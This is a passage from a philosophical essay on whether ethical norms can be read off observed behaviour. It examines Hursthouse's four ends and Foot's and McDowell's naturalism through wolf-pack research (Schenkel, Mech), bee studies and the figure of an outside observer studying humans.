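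Hare concludes from the same example that there is often no determinate answer to how common a trait ought to be in a species, because whether the trait helps an animal depends on its circumstances. The elk and bison studies support him to some extent, but they also suggest a reply. A norm can include the circumstances, as the norm for dancing bees must. A wolf that held back from a bison when the pack needed its help would be a much better candidate for having a defect, and we can say so without knowing how many free riders a pack ought to contain.

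### The alpha wolf

The idea that wolf packs are hierarchies in which the strongest animal fights its way to the top came from studies of captive wolves. In 1934, the zoologist Rudolf Schenkel began watching wolves at Basel Zoo, where up to ten lived in an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. His *Expression Studies on Wolves* (1947) describes violent rivalries every winter and separate rankings for males and females. The top male and top female, which he called alpha animals, constantly kept rivals down. High-ranking wolves sometimes attacked the weakest wolf, and in some cases fatally wounded it.

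Schenkel wrote that captivity in the zoo prevented the normal course of the wolves' social life, since a pair could not leave the others to raise its young. He also watched wolves in Zurich, jackals, foxes and domestic dogs, partly to separate the effects of captivity from ordinary behaviour. But these animals were also captive or domestic, so the comparison could not show him how wolves lived in the wild. He found no thorough study of social life among wild wolves, and wrote that animal novels by Jack London and others gave an approximate picture of it. In a footnote he mentioned the possibility, which he had found in a 1944 book, that a pack is simply a pair of wolves and their young.

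The footnote turned out to be right. The American biologist L. David Mech did much to spread the mistake before he did much to correct it. He acknowledges in *Wolf News and Information* that his 1970 book, which stayed in print until 2022, helped to popularise the alpha wolf. From 1986 to 1998 he spent his summers with a pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, far from people who might hunt it. The wolves became so used to him that he could watch them from a metre away. He and an assistant recorded every time one wolf adopted a submissive posture towards another.

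Mech (1999), in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, reported seeing no contests for dominance among wolves in 13 summers. The rest of the pack still submitted to the breeding male, and the younger wolves submitted to both parents. One old female brought home a dried-out hare and went out of her way to present it to the male, who kept it from the others and chewed it for at least twenty minutes. The breeding pair were the parents of most of the others and had not won their position in a fight. Young wolves usually leave at one or two years old, find a mate and start a pack of their own.

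The wolves Schenkel studied at Basel could not leave. Mech compares drawing conclusions about wild packs from captive ones to studying human families in refugee camps. He accepts that labels such as "alpha" were probably appropriate for the captive groups, so the mistake was in treating that setting as representative of how wolves live, not in Schenkel's observations. Nobody could have discovered this mistake by watching the same enclosure more closely.

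According to Moral Apologetics, Foot judges an animal by the normal habitat of its species, not by where it happens to live, such as a zoo. That gives the right result for Basel, but an observer still has to know which habitat is normal. Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* describes packs in Yellowstone that grow very large because elk are plentiful and a young wolf that leaves risks being attacked by its neighbours. The Druid Peak pack, one of the five in the elk study, reached 37 wolves in 2001. Such a pack may have several breeding females, which sometimes compete, and the wolf researcher David Ausband thinks "alpha" is a fair description of the dominant one.

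Ausband estimates that before people resumed hunting and trapping wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of packs there had more than one breeding pair. Since 2009 he has found only one such pack in Idaho. The wolves of Ellesmere Island lived as a family even though no hunters kept their pack small, so people did not create the family pack. But someone who studied only Idaho today might think that wolves always live in family packs.

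It is also unclear how much of the trouble at Basel came from captivity and how much from putting unrelated adults together. Studying a captive family would help to separate the two. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves* (2016) examines one such family, but notes that little research has been done on dominance in family packs of any kind.

Mech's work also complicates Foot's example of the wolf that doesn't hunt. He found that the male did most of the foraging and brought food to the female and pups, while the female did most of the pup care and defense. A mother at the den may live for some time on food she did not catch. She isn't a free rider, but an observer can tell this only by knowing what else she does for the pack and what stage of life she is in.

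### People as a visiting zoologist might see them

In the last chapter of *Sociobiology* (1975), the American biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed looking at human beings as a zoologist from another planet might when cataloguing the earth's social species. He thought the humanities and social sciences would look like specialised branches of biology to such an observer. He also suggested that it might be time to take ethics out of the hands of philosophers for a while.

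Some biologists were already studying people with the methods they used on other animals, in a field known as human ethology. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed people in many societies through a lens that pointed sideways, so they would not know he was filming them. He found that people in places as far apart as Europe, Bali and New Guinea briefly raise their eyebrows when they greet someone in a friendly way. He also filmed children born deaf and blind. They smiled, laughed and cried much as other children do, although they could not have seen or heard anyone else do so.

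An outsider could have made both discoveries. As in good work on bees, one came from comparing widely different settings and the other from studying what develops without the usual opportunities to learn. But they reveal very little about how people ought to treat each other. Eibl-Eibesfeldt reported that Japanese adults tended to suppress the eyebrow greeting because they considered it improper. An ethologist can record this, along with the other ways Japanese people greet each other, but the film does not show whether someone who suppresses the gesture is being cold or polite.

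The British philosopher Mary Midgley replied to Wilson in *Beast and Man* (1978). She agreed with him that human beings are animals with an inherited nature, and she criticised philosophers and social scientists who wrote as if people were born blank. She also thought people had been unfair to wolves by picturing them as a shepherd does when a wolf is taking a lamb. But she opposed Wilson's hope that biology would take over the study of human motives and ethics. She thought that describing a person's nervous system could not replace understanding what the person wanted and how those wants conflicted. Her view therefore gives some encouragement to an outsider who would study people as a naturalist studies animals, but the outsider could not rely on biology alone.

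Connell (2019), in *Aristotle for the modern ethicist*, argues that Midgley's emphasis on how closely human lives are bound together is truer to Aristotle than most recent virtue ethics. Aristotle described the characters and ways of life of many animals, and his study of human character in some respects continued that work. He thought that a human being makes no more sense without a community than an ant does without an anthill. He began his study of each kind with a mature, flourishing specimen.

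This is sensible advice for studying oaks, because foresters rarely disagree about which ones are thriving. A visiting zoologist would find it harder to follow with people. The zoologist might choose a rich old man with eleven grandchildren, or a nun who has spent forty years in prayer and nursing, and the two would lead to very different natural histories. To choose between them, the zoologist would already need some idea of what it is for a human life to go well.

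An outsider studying people would have a similar problem finding the right setting. Mech could correct the picture from Basel by comparing the captive wolves there with wild ones on Ellesmere Island. No human population is wild in this sense, because every community, including small foraging societies, lives partly by customs that people have made. Some settings do plainly distort human life, and Mech's comparison with refugee camps works because his readers know that. They didn't have to survey camps and villages to find out, because they already know that people need safety, a home and some say in where they go, and they can see that a camp provides little of this.

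The visitor also could not use some of the methods that worked on bees. Lin and colleagues could remove half the audience from a dance floor to see whether the dancers would keep dancing, but doing that to a village would be unethical. The visitor could still compare villages that had lost people for other reasons, as epidemiologists do, so this limit would slow the inquiry without stopping it. Such comparisons could not replace the judgment about function that every one of the animal studies needed, namely what a dance or a hunt contributes and to whom.

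Hursthouse judges that a purely ethological account of humans would be too thin for ethics. An ethologist could establish that people raise children together, share food, and sometimes leave dangerous work to others when enough people are available. Wolves do all of this too, and zoologists can study them for years without needing to decide whether a wolf that holds back is defective. But a person deciding whether to leave dangerous work to the neighbours does need an answer, and learning how often other people have done so will not provide it.

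## The four ends and what an observer can establish about each

Hursthouse would decide whether a wolf that holds back from a hunt is defective by asking how its behaviour affects the four ends, which range from its own survival to the good functioning of its pack. She would ask the same about the character of a person who leaves dangerous work to the neighbours. An outsider could use her list as a checklist if it could find out whether a given trait serves each end. This is mostly possible for wolves. For people, it is fairly easy to tell whether a trait serves survival but much harder to tell whether it serves enjoyment, because Hursthouse's account of human enjoyment already includes a judgment about which pleasures are good.

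### From plants to social animals

Hursthouse starts with plants and adds ends as living things become more complex. *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings* (Roy, 2017) follows her steps and compares them with Foot's. A botanist judges a plant's parts, such as its roots, and its operations, such as taking up water, by whether they help the plant survive and its species continue. Foot applied these two ends to every living thing. Hursthouse thinks they are enough only for plants and perhaps very simple animals such as sponges.

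Most animals also act. A lettuce absorbs its food where it stands, but a hawk has to see a mouse, fly down and catch it. Reproduction usually takes action too, since many animals court a mate or guard their eggs. Hursthouse therefore adds actions to the aspects she evaluates. Roy points out that this changes little, because Foot already counted actions among an animal's operations.

For animals that feel pleasure and pain, Hursthouse adds a further end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their species, and adds emotions and desires to the aspects. An animal with excellent teeth and digestion is still defective if it has no desire to eat, and so is one that doesn't fear its predators. For animals that live in groups, she adds the good functioning of the group as another end. A social animal can fail to contribute to it by staying away from the hunt, not grooming others or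 refusing to play.

Hursthouse says she doesn't know enough physiology to give an example of a bodily part that serves the group, but the honeybee's sting is one. A worker's sting is barbed, so it lodges in a mammal's skin and she dies after using it. It does little for her own survival, but it defends the hive. The bee also shows that group life need not come after pleasure and pain. Anyone who opens a hive can see that bees live in groups, but it is much harder to tell whether a bee enjoys anything. An observer needs some view of an animal's mind to know which ends apply.

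### What Hursthouse evaluates in people

For people, Hursthouse adds acting from reasons to the aspects, since she thinks other animals act only from inclination. According to Settegast, she excludes bodily parts and operations when judging whether someone is a good human being. She considers only what reason and choice can shape, namely people's actions for reasons, their emotions and desires, and their occasional actions from inclination.

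The philosopher Christoph Halbig objects that leaving out health breaks the continuity between people and other living things. Settegast replies that the ways we evaluate plants and animals already differ, and that a family resemblance among them is enough. Even if Settegast is right, an outsider loses its easiest evidence, because defects like lameness and blindness, which naturalists agree about most readily, no longer affect how a person is evaluated. A person's reasons are harder to observe. One person may hand in a lost wallet because it belongs to someone else and another because a policeman is watching, but a film of the two might look the same.

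Hursthouse uses the ends to evaluate character traits, not single actions. *A summary of Chapter 09 Naturalism*, a blog post on her book, gives some of her reasons for thinking that the familiar virtues pass. Courage helps people defend themselves and their children, and without honesty they could not cooperate or pass on knowledge to the next generation. These are claims about cause and effect, and an observer with good records could test them to some extent. The records for people would correspond roughly to those that naturalists keep for wolves:

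| End | What a naturalist can record in wolves | The matching record in people |
|---|---|---|
| Individual survival | Age and cause of death, weight, injuries | Life expectancy, causes of death, hunger and illness |
| Continuance of the species | Pups born, pups still alive in winter, young that leave and breed | Births, deaths in childhood, who feeds and teaches the children |
| Characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain | Play, rest, appetite, limping, stress hormones in droppings | What people seek and avoid, what they say they feel, smiles and tears |
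| Good functioning of the group | Success in hunting, sharing of food, fights within the pack | Violence, trust, care of the sick, how people divide food and work |

### Survival

Survival is the easiest end to observe. A naturalist can put radio collars on wolves, find out which ones die and compare those with the survivors. Demographers have far better records for people, and an outsider could read those records without any moral education.

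A longer life isn't always a better one, even for an animal. Wolves in zoos usually live much longer than wild wolves, but we don't conclude that wolves ought to live in zoos. Pacific salmon die soon after spawning, and a salmon that never spawned and lived another year would not be a better salmon. Hursthouse means survival in the way characteristic of the species, so the observer has to know the rest of the life cycle to know how long an animal should be expected to survive.

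People disagree about how to weigh survival against other things. Judged by survival alone, someone who reaches ninety by never taking a risk for anyone has done well. Copp and Sobel suggest that being selfish, detached and cautious might, for the most part, benefit a person just as honesty and kindness are supposed to. An outsider could at least test whether selfish people live longer. If they did, the outsider would still not know whether selfishness was a virtue on Hursthouse's account, which requires a trait to serve all the ends together.

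### Continuance of the species

Biologists' standard objection to this end is that natural selection does not generally favour traits for the good of the species. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills another male's cubs. Their mothers then become fertile sooner and bear his cubs. The killing spreads his genes but does nothing to help the species continue. By Hursthouse's standard it looks like a defect, although it is a regular part of how lions live. The blog post on her book suggests replacing the continuance of the species with the survival of an animal's children and kin. That would fit the biology better, but it would also mean that a lion who kills another male's cubs is doing well.

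A defender of Hursthouse can again separate what a trait does now from why it evolved, and an observer can see which traits help enough members of a species breed and raise young. But this doesn't solve the problem of infanticide by male lions. Under Thompson's rule, we judge an individual defective by comparing it with its kind, so we can't use the rule to say that male lions as a kind have a defect. The naturalist would have to leave infanticide out of the lion's natural history or admit that lions don't always live in ways that serve their species.

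It is also unclear how much each individual should contribute to reproduction. Most of the wolves in the pack Mech watched were not breeding, and nothing was wrong with them. Similarly, when people choose a celibate life of contemplation, Hursthouse asks whether the choice is compatible with the virtues. It may be selfish or foolish in one person and part of a good life in another. An outsider therefore can't learn much about people's character from how many children they have.

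With humans, we also have to ask how many there ought to be. If couples in a country have one child on average, a demographer can calculate how fast its population will shrink, but this doesn't show whether the parents have failed at anything.

### Enjoyment and freedom from pain

Hursthouse doesn't count every pleasure as good for an animal or every pain as bad. A dog that felt no pain would be defective, because pain helps dogs avoid injury. An animal that suffers while giving birth is not defective if her pain is within the usual range for her species. For animals, then, a naturalist has to learn the usual range, and can do so by watching enough of them in suitable conditions.

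For people, an observer needs to know more than the usual range of enjoyments. According to Copp and Sobel, Hursthouse holds that the enjoyments characteristic of human beings are those that we can rightly see as good. For centuries, Roman crowds enjoyed watching gladiators kill one another. A visiting zoologist might list this among the pleasures of the species, but Hursthouse would leave it out, however many people had enjoyed it. Because her definition of the end includes a judgment about which pleasures are good, an outsider that couldn't already tell good pleasures from bad ones couldn't say what the end was.

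She does offer one sign of enjoyment that is easier to observe, which she calls the "smile factor". Virtuous people, she says, do things with zest, and it shows in their faces and voices. Roy doubts that this would persuade an immoralist, who could attribute the smiles to self-deception. It wouldn't help an outsider much either. Bullies also smile, so an outsider watching faces could often tell that people were enjoying what they did, but not whether they should enjoy it.

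Pain is easier to recognize as bad. Hunger, untreated injuries and terror are bad for nearly everyone, and an outsider that had studied famines could see this without a theory of virtue. Grief is harder to assess because a father who felt nothing when his child died would be spared pain, like the dog that can't feel it, but most people would think something was wrong with him. Pain protects the dog from injury, but grief doesn't protect the father in a comparable way. To see what he lacks, the outsider has to understand that grief is part of loving someone.

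### The good functioning of the group

Hursthouse says a social group functions well when it serves the other three ends, helping its members to survive, to contribute to the continuance of the species, and to enjoy what their species characteristically enjoys, free from uncharacteristic pain. A naturalist can therefore judge a pack by whether its wolves eat, raise pups and get on with one another. Because enjoyment is one of those ends, an outsider can't fully judge a human town without knowing which enjoyments are good, but it could still learn a great deal from how many children died or how often people attacked one another.

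The definition also leaves open who belongs to the group. Wolves sometimes kill wolves from neighbouring packs, so what helps one pack may harm another. People belong to families, firms and nations at once. The philosopher Gary Watson asked whether an objective theory could establish that a gangster can't be a good human being. A gang may keep its members alive, give them a good time and support their children, while terrifying the rest of the street. If the group is the whole city, the gangster harms it. An observer can measure that harm, but has to decide whether the gangster's group is the gang or the city.

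Even within a single group, someone has to decide how to weigh the members against one another. A family might thrive because one daughter does all the work and never leaves the house. Hursthouse could say that the family functions badly because it doesn't foster the daughter's enjoyment. She would surely be right, but an outsider who added up the family's health, children and cheerfulness might conclude that it functions well.

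John Hare makes a more general complaint. According to Moral Apologetics, he argues that Hursthouse's account cannot explain why some dispositions to pursue the four ends are good and others are not, since the gangster pursues all four. But Hursthouse never meant the ends to replace ethical judgment, and someone who already had a decent ethical outlook could use them to think about what was wrong with the gang. Hare's complaint is a bigger problem for an outsider that has only the ends to go on.

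### Why there is no fifth end

Hursthouse does not add a fifth end for reason, though reason seems at least as great an addition to an animal's life as living in groups. She considers two traditional candidates and rejects both. One is preparing the soul for an afterlife, which she thinks would make the theory supernaturalist. The other is contemplation, the life of theoretical thought that Aristotle ranked highest, and she remarks that even philosophers have baulked at endorsing it. Roy thinks she dismisses contemplation too hastily and defends a version of it as an end. Settegast gives her a better argument for stopping at four. On this reading, reason changes how people pursue all their ends, so it does not need an end of its own.

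An outsider could observe people preparing for an afterlife as easily as it could observe them eating. In many societies people pray, fast and bury their dead with care, and say they do so for the sake of a life to come. But no observer can see whether prayers secure an afterlife, whereas a naturalist can see whether a hunt feeds the wolves.

Ronald Sandler argues in *Character and Environment* (2007) that Hursthouse should add meaningfulness, knowledge and autonomy as ends for rational animals. As Roy explains, Sandler thinks people can care about the meaning of their lives in a way that squid cannot. He also thinks a naturalist can include religious people's sense of meaning, because it depends on their projects and relationships in this world.

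Roy replies that a meaningful life and a flourishing life are so closely connected that adding meaning as an end would tell us nothing new. But a scientist who wears herself out over a vaccine, far from her family and in poor health, may have a meaningful life without a flourishing one. Roy's reply about knowledge is better. Sandler points out that we count studiousness and openness as virtues partly because they help people learn. Roy answers that Hursthouse uses the ends to find out which traits are virtues, so Sandler can't simply use the virtues to find out what the ends are. Knowledge also helps people survive and live together, which may be enough to explain why they value it.

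David McPherson, whose work includes *Cosmic Outlooks and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, also thinks that the list leaves out the search for meaning. This criticism is appealing because people sometimes give up comfort, children and even their lives for a cause or a god, and an outsider with only Hursthouse's list might record them as failing on nearly every item. The outsider could try to explain the sacrifice by its benefits to the group, but some people make such sacrifices alone and benefit nobody.

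Roy finds a different gap by considering prolonged solitary confinement. Prisoners may have enough food and shelter and still suffer serious psychological harm from being alone. Roy concludes that people need recognition from others, and that we should judge character traits partly by whether they lead people to give it. Hursthouse could answer that the prisoners' suffering already counts as pain. An outsider could discover the need for recognition without settling whether it deserves a separate place on the list. The prisoners' distress shows what people gain from company, much as the poor dancing of isolated bees showed what bees gain from it.

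### Whether the ends fit together

Hursthouse requires a trait to serve all the ends together, which would be impossible if the ends were bound to conflict. Enjoyment and the good of the group often seem to conflict. *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity*, from the same blog, mentions people who regard sexual temperance as an advanced form of self-deception. They would say it may suit the group but spoils the individual's pleasure. Hursthouse maintains that people can still develop traits that both benefit them and make them good human beings.

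The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that human needs and capacities could fit together so well. Lott, in *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?*, quotes his remark that evolution suggests human beings are "to some degree a mess". Williams thought that our symbolic and cultural capacities had developed so rapidly that no form of life was likely to satisfy us entirely, as individuals or as societies. Since Darwin, we have had no reason to think that anyone designed our instincts and powers to work together, and Williams thought human history looked much as one would expect if they didn't work together.

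Lott explains that neo-Aristotelians can't ignore this because they use the human life form as a standard for individuals. If having one virtue made it impossible to have another, everyone would be defective no matter how they lived, and the standard would contradict itself. Thompson accepts that no bobcat has ever fit the complete description of its species, but that is only because something goes wrong for every bobcat. It would be much worse if no bobcat could possibly fit the description.

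Lott also defends the view that the virtues are compatible. Evolution may have given people tendencies to both aggression and compassion, but a tendency isn't a virtue, and the virtues are supposed to correct such tendencies. Virtues also differ from skills. A person can have a skill without wanting to use it, but nobody can be charitable and indifferent to people in need. So the fact that few people have time to become both a great painter and a great chemist doesn't show that the virtues conflict. The miseries of history may show only that people keep failing to live as they should. Lott argues that we couldn't call human life a mess without some idea of how it is supposed to go.

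These replies remove several bad arguments for conflict, but they don't show that harmony is possible. If centuries of misery are compatible with a harmonious human nature, an observer will need other evidence to find out whether human nature is harmonious.

Hursthouse denies that we can find this out by observation. As Settegast explains her reply, we always read history in light of our beliefs about how human life works. Someone who concludes from history that people can never flourish is expressing a pessimistic outlook, which the facts alone don't establish. She adds that thinking about what to do would be pointless if people could never flourish whatever they did, so anyone who engages in ethical thought presupposes that the ends can be brought into harmony. Hursthouse (2012), in *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, treats doubts like Williams's as a challenge to ethical thought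 in general, not to virtue ethics in particular.

The argument from presupposition seems too strong. All of a doctor's patients will die eventually, and the doctor still has good reason to treat them. Similarly, someone who thought that no human life could go entirely well could still try to make one go less badly. And even if people, including Williams, can't deliberate without assuming that harmony is possible, the assumption might be false.

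Hursthouse's reply also concedes a major limit on what an outsider can learn by observation. If she is right, even a perfect record of every human life would not show an observer whether the four ends are compatible. The observer would have to accept the answer from people who already think ethically, or start to think ethically about human life.

She may have conceded more than she needed to. Mech watched a wolf family feed, rest and raise pups together, which is good evidence that a wolf's ends are compatible. An outsider might likewise come across a human family whose members are healthy, enjoy one another's company, bring up their children well and help their neighbours. That would surely be some evidence that human ends are compatible too. But the outsider would already need to know a good deal about human life to recognise that the children were being brought up well, or that nobody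 was silently sacrificing their own happiness for the others.

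## Why acting for reasons separates how people live from how they should live

A naturalist can find out how bobcats bring up their young, and the answer is much the same wherever bobcats live. Hursthouse thinks nobody will find such an answer for human beings. Mothers, grandparents, nannies and boarding schools all bring up children, and people can ask whether any of these arrangements is good and change it if it isn't. She concludes that the only characteristically human way of living is a rational way. In a sentence Settegast quotes, she defines this as "any way that we can rightly see as good". She accepts that many people don't live like that. If she is right, an outsider could watch people for centuries without learning from their behaviour how they should live.

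### A description with nothing to record

An observer who reads "Deer escape by speed" knows what to look for. Someone with a stopwatch can time the deer, see that wolves catch the slow ones, and pick out a lame deer as defective. Hursthouse's statement, put in the same form, would be "people do what they can rightly see as good", which contains nothing that a camera could record. Suppose grown children in one village look after their old parents at home, and those in the next village pay for a nursing home. The statement may be true of both villages, one or neither, depending on how good the villagers' reasons are. The observer has to judge those reasons before it can say which village shows the human way of living, so it can't use the statement to judge them.

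The difficulty comes from the word "rightly". Without it, the statement would be that people do what they see as good, and an anthropologist could check that by asking them. Their answers would record what people have approved of, including duels. But Hursthouse counts only the cases in which people were right to approve, and the anthropologist could not tell from the record which cases those are.

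Some statements about animals are almost as general, such as "Wolves eat what they can catch," but a naturalist can fill in the details, such as elk or bison, by following the wolves. According to Settegast, Hursthouse thinks it hopeless to list people's characteristic enjoyments or ways of looking after children, beyond a few commonplaces. Nature more or less fixes how a wolf achieves its ends, whereas people decide how to pursue theirs and can change their minds.

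Settegast adds that people make some facts about human life true by acting on them. Friends can trust one another with secrets partly because people think that friends should keep them. If enough people stopped thinking so, friendship would change. So evidence about how people have lived so far doesn't settle what human nature is. A visitor to the ancient Mediterranean would have found slavery in city after city. The people who later campaigned against slavery argued that nobody had a good reason to own another person, which could be true however common slavery had been. In time, most countries changed their laws.

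### The wolf that can ask why

The philosopher John McDowell made a similar point about Foot's views in his essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), using an imaginary wolf that acquires reason. *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha, 2019) explains that this wolf, unlike an ordinary one, can detach itself from its impulses. It can think of things to do that don't come naturally to wolves, and it can ask whether an impulse is worth following.

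Suppose a pack is setting off after an elk, and a wolf that can reason wonders why it should go with them. Telling it that wolves hunt in packs won't help, because it is asking whether to do what wolves do. Telling it that wolves need to cooperate to catch large prey is more relevant, but that is a judgment about the kind, and it doesn't follow that this wolf needs to cooperate today. If the pack is large, the wolf might have noticed that the others can bring down an elk without it. The pack probably would need its help with bison, but the wolf could still ask why the pack's need should matter more than its own risk of being trampled.

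There may be a good reason for the wolf to help with the hunt. The others fed it when it was a pup, and they will go hungry if the hunt fails. A decent wolf might find that conclusive, but another wolf that knows just as much about what wolves need might not see it as a reason at all. One of them is presumably mistaken, and more facts about wolves' needs would not by themselves show which.

McDowell's argument allows that the reasoning wolf might think the question over and then hunt exactly as it did before. Someone filming the pack would notice no change, but the wolf would now be hunting because it had judged that it should, and that judgment could be right or wrong. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, quote McDowell's conclusion that once an animal can reason, the nature of its species loses its previously unquestioned authority over how the animal behaves. Copp and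 Sobel have used the same idea to ask why the four ends should bind people at all.

McDowell wrote the essay before *Natural Goodness* came out. Hendley (2009), in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, thinks its argument applies to the book too, but argues that it only clarifies what we can defensibly take from Foot and gives no reason to reject her. That seems right about the wolf. What its pack needs surely matters to what it should do, and a wolf that didn't care whether the others starved would be deliberating badly. But it can't settle what to do just by consulting a description of how wolves live.

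### Does reason change the whole animal?

Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, argues against the view that a human being is an animal much like the others, with a power of reflection added on top. If that view were right, an outsider might be able to confine this problem to a small part of human life, because a naturalist could describe how humans eat and feed their young without studying how they reflect. An additive theory of this kind starts with an account of perception and desire that doesn't mention reasons, then adds reason as an independent capacity that monitors what we perceive and desire and regulates what we do about it.

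Boyle raises two difficulties, each modelled on a classic problem for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. The Interaction Problem is to explain how reason could work properly with capacities that are independent of it. If a desire for cake were just a push, like a gust of wind, a person might use reason to resist it, but it is hard to see how she could judge it justified. The Unity Problem concerns the word "I". A rider may know that her horse is hungry without being hungry herself. If a person's reason were related to her animal side as a rider is to a horse, she would have no obvious right to think "I am hungry" instead of "it is hungry" when she needed lunch.

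Boyle's alternative, in *Essentially Rational Animals*, is that reason transforms all our principal mental powers and makes our minds different in kind from those of nonrational animals. Ward draws on Boyle in *Transformative Embodied Cognition* to criticise recent work on how thinking depends on the body. Ward objects that this work tends to treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of skilled movement, even though the work is meant to avoid separating the mind from the body.

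If Boyle is right, an outsider can't safely start by studying the activities that people share with wolves. A wolf that ignores fresh meat all day is probably full or ill. A woman who doesn't eat all day may be keeping Ramadan, taking part in a hunger strike or leaving the food for her children. Her body might be in the same state in each case, but she would be doing different things, and whether anything was wrong with her would depend on which of them she was doing.

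The same is true of parenting. In 1938 and 1939, Jewish parents in Germany and the countries it had taken over put thousands of children on trains to Britain, and many never saw them again. An observer who knew only that parents had sent small children away with strangers might have classed this as abandonment. To see that the parents were protecting their children, it would have had to understand what they feared and hoped. Knowing the kind of animal was enough to show that Thompson's shark wasn't eating, but it isn't enough here, because other people have sent children away to be rid of them.

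Cadilha thinks that McDowell, whose view of reason is close to Boyle's, draws too sharp a line between people and other animals. She points out that on his account adults don't feel pain the way infants do, because all adult experience involves concepts. She also mentions experiments suggesting that other primates share our dislike of unequal treatment, and quotes the philosopher Jay Bernstein, who agrees that human ways of nurturing the young don't reduce to those of apes but denies that the demands of reason wholly form them. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, an abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, goes further. It argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which people do, they don't perceive at all, which is hard to believe of a hawk that spots a mouse.

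These objections are convincing about infants and about much of what adults' bodies do. A newborn turns towards the breast before it has a reason for anything, and an outsider could study this in much the same way as it would study bobcats. But the case against learning human norms from behaviour requires only that adults can ask whether they should go on living as they do, and sometimes change as a result. It doesn't depend on Boyle's claim about all our mental powers. Cadilha herself accepts that adults can do this, since she says that thinking about what should be the case is neither automatic nor an instinct.

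### Finding the few who live well

The way of life characteristic of a species can be rare among its members, in mayflies as well as in people. Few mayflies live to breed, but a naturalist can pick out those that do because the species depends on them. A naturalist can't use this test to pick out the people Hursthouse would call good, since slave owners also raised healthy children for generations and have descendants alive today.

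A defender could reply, very likely correctly, that no society would last long if its members never told the truth or looked after a child. An observer could confirm this. But keeping a species going takes much less virtue than Hursthouse expects of a good human being. If an outsider were told that only one person in a hundred lived in the truly human way, it could not identify that person by studying who survived and who had children.

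### Brown's defence of a human life form

In *Really Naturalizing Virtue*, Brown (2005) thinks that Hursthouse overstated human variety when she called it "of quite a different order" from variety in other species. People seem unusually varied partly because we pay such close attention to one another. When ethologists watch other animals equally closely, they often find more variation than they expected. Evidence about wolves supports him, since packs in Yellowstone and Idaho differ in how many females breed. Brown also argues that human variety has limits, since people invent elaborate meals but their nutritional needs stay the same.

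Brown gives good reason to think that human beings have a life form, as the outsider argument requires. But we can learn little about conduct from the features that stay constant. Guests at a dinner all need protein, for example, but they still have to work out who should have the last piece of fish.

Brown also considers what would follow if most people became cruel and dishonest. If "characteristic" meant "usual", those traits would become part of the standard for a good human being. He avoids this result by distinguishing statistical normality (what most members of a species are like) from biological normality (whether their parts and traits perform their functions). Heart disease would still be a malfunction if most people had it. Dishonesty could likewise be a defect in a population of liars, and most people could, without paradox, be poor examples of their kind.

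This works for hearts because physiologists know what a heart is for. For character, Brown relies on two ultimate ends, survival and reproduction, and treats Hursthouse's other two, enjoyment and the good of the group, as ways of achieving them. An outsider could investigate which traits have helped people survive and reproduce, since that is a question about causes. It might find that honesty helps, but it might also find that a ruthless landowner with many healthy children was functioning well by this standard.

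People's power to choose their own ends raises a further problem. Brown takes Hursthouse to mean that a rational person takes the right steps towards the right ends, which are the natural ones. By that standard, he says, a woman who gave up having children to seek unity with God would be irrational, which he finds too rigid. Hursthouse is more lenient about celibacy than this suggests. Brown prefers a view descended from David Hume, on which people are rational if they take effective steps towards their ends, whatever those are, so the celibate woman can be rational. Whether her choice also serves her natural ends is a separate, empirical question. She may lose some of them and gain others, and Brown remarks that life involves trade-offs anyway.

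An outsider could make good use of Brown's account of rationality, because it can often observe whether people achieve their aims. It could see that a burglar who studies the alarm system reasons better than one who doesn't, but it would not learn from this whether burglary is wrong.

Brown accepts this limit. He concludes that the theory describes how people reason about one another's character, not how they ought to reason. More water might make an oak a better oak, he says, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to water it. He suggests that natural selection may have disposed us to admire traits that help people survive and reproduce, but says this wouldn't make the admiration correct. To get guidance from the theory, one would have to add a commitment that natural history could not supply, such as that people ought to develop the traits that serve their natural ends. An outsider that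 followed Brown might become very good at predicting whom people will admire, but it would still have to ask somebody whether those people should be admired.

### Common reasoning and sound reasoning

The naturalist can answer more directly that reasoning is itself something humans do. Children start asking "why?" at about three, and adults argue in court and at home. An outsider could describe this behavior as von Frisch described the dances of bees and, unlike him, could also ask its subjects for their reasons.

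McDowell would object that this misunderstands what it means to call people rational animals. As Sachs (2011) explains his view in *The Shape of a Good Question*, our rationality is part of an account of how creatures like us can experience and describe the world at all, rather than an empirical fact about us like walking on two legs. That may be true of rationality in McDowell's sense, but an outsider can still observe that people argue.

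The outsider could not learn from its notes which arguments were good. A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s shows why. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right. A psychologist who writes up the results still counts the popular answer as wrong, having worked through the puzzle, and no survey could have replaced that reasoning.

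A defender of the naturalist might reply that how eyes usually work can also differ from how they should work. Most people over fifty need reading glasses, but blurred print is not the standard for human eyesight. We know what eyes are for, and an optician can test them with a chart. Perhaps practical reasoning also has a function, and an outsider could discover what good reasoning is by finding out which kind of reasoning serves that function.

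Foot's theory does offer something like a function. Hlobil and Nieswandt quote Anselm Müller's summary that good reasons are the ones people have to act on for a human society to get on well. The human life form would then set the standard for reasoning as it does for sight, and they defend Foot on this point. But they don't think anyone could learn the standard just by studying people who flourish. Reasoning well is part of flourishing, so we couldn't pick out the flourishing people without already knowing something about good reasons. An optician can test sight without this problem, because the letters on the chart are the same whether or not the patient can read them.

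Wason's puzzle is also easier for an outsider than most questions about how to live, because anyone who knows logic can solve it without having met a human being. But if Thompson is right that standards of practical reasoning may differ between kinds of reasoning animal, an outsider can't work out from logic alone whether people reason well about promises or about the care of their parents. It would have to learn that from human beings, who often reason badly, so it would need a way to tell which of them to believe.

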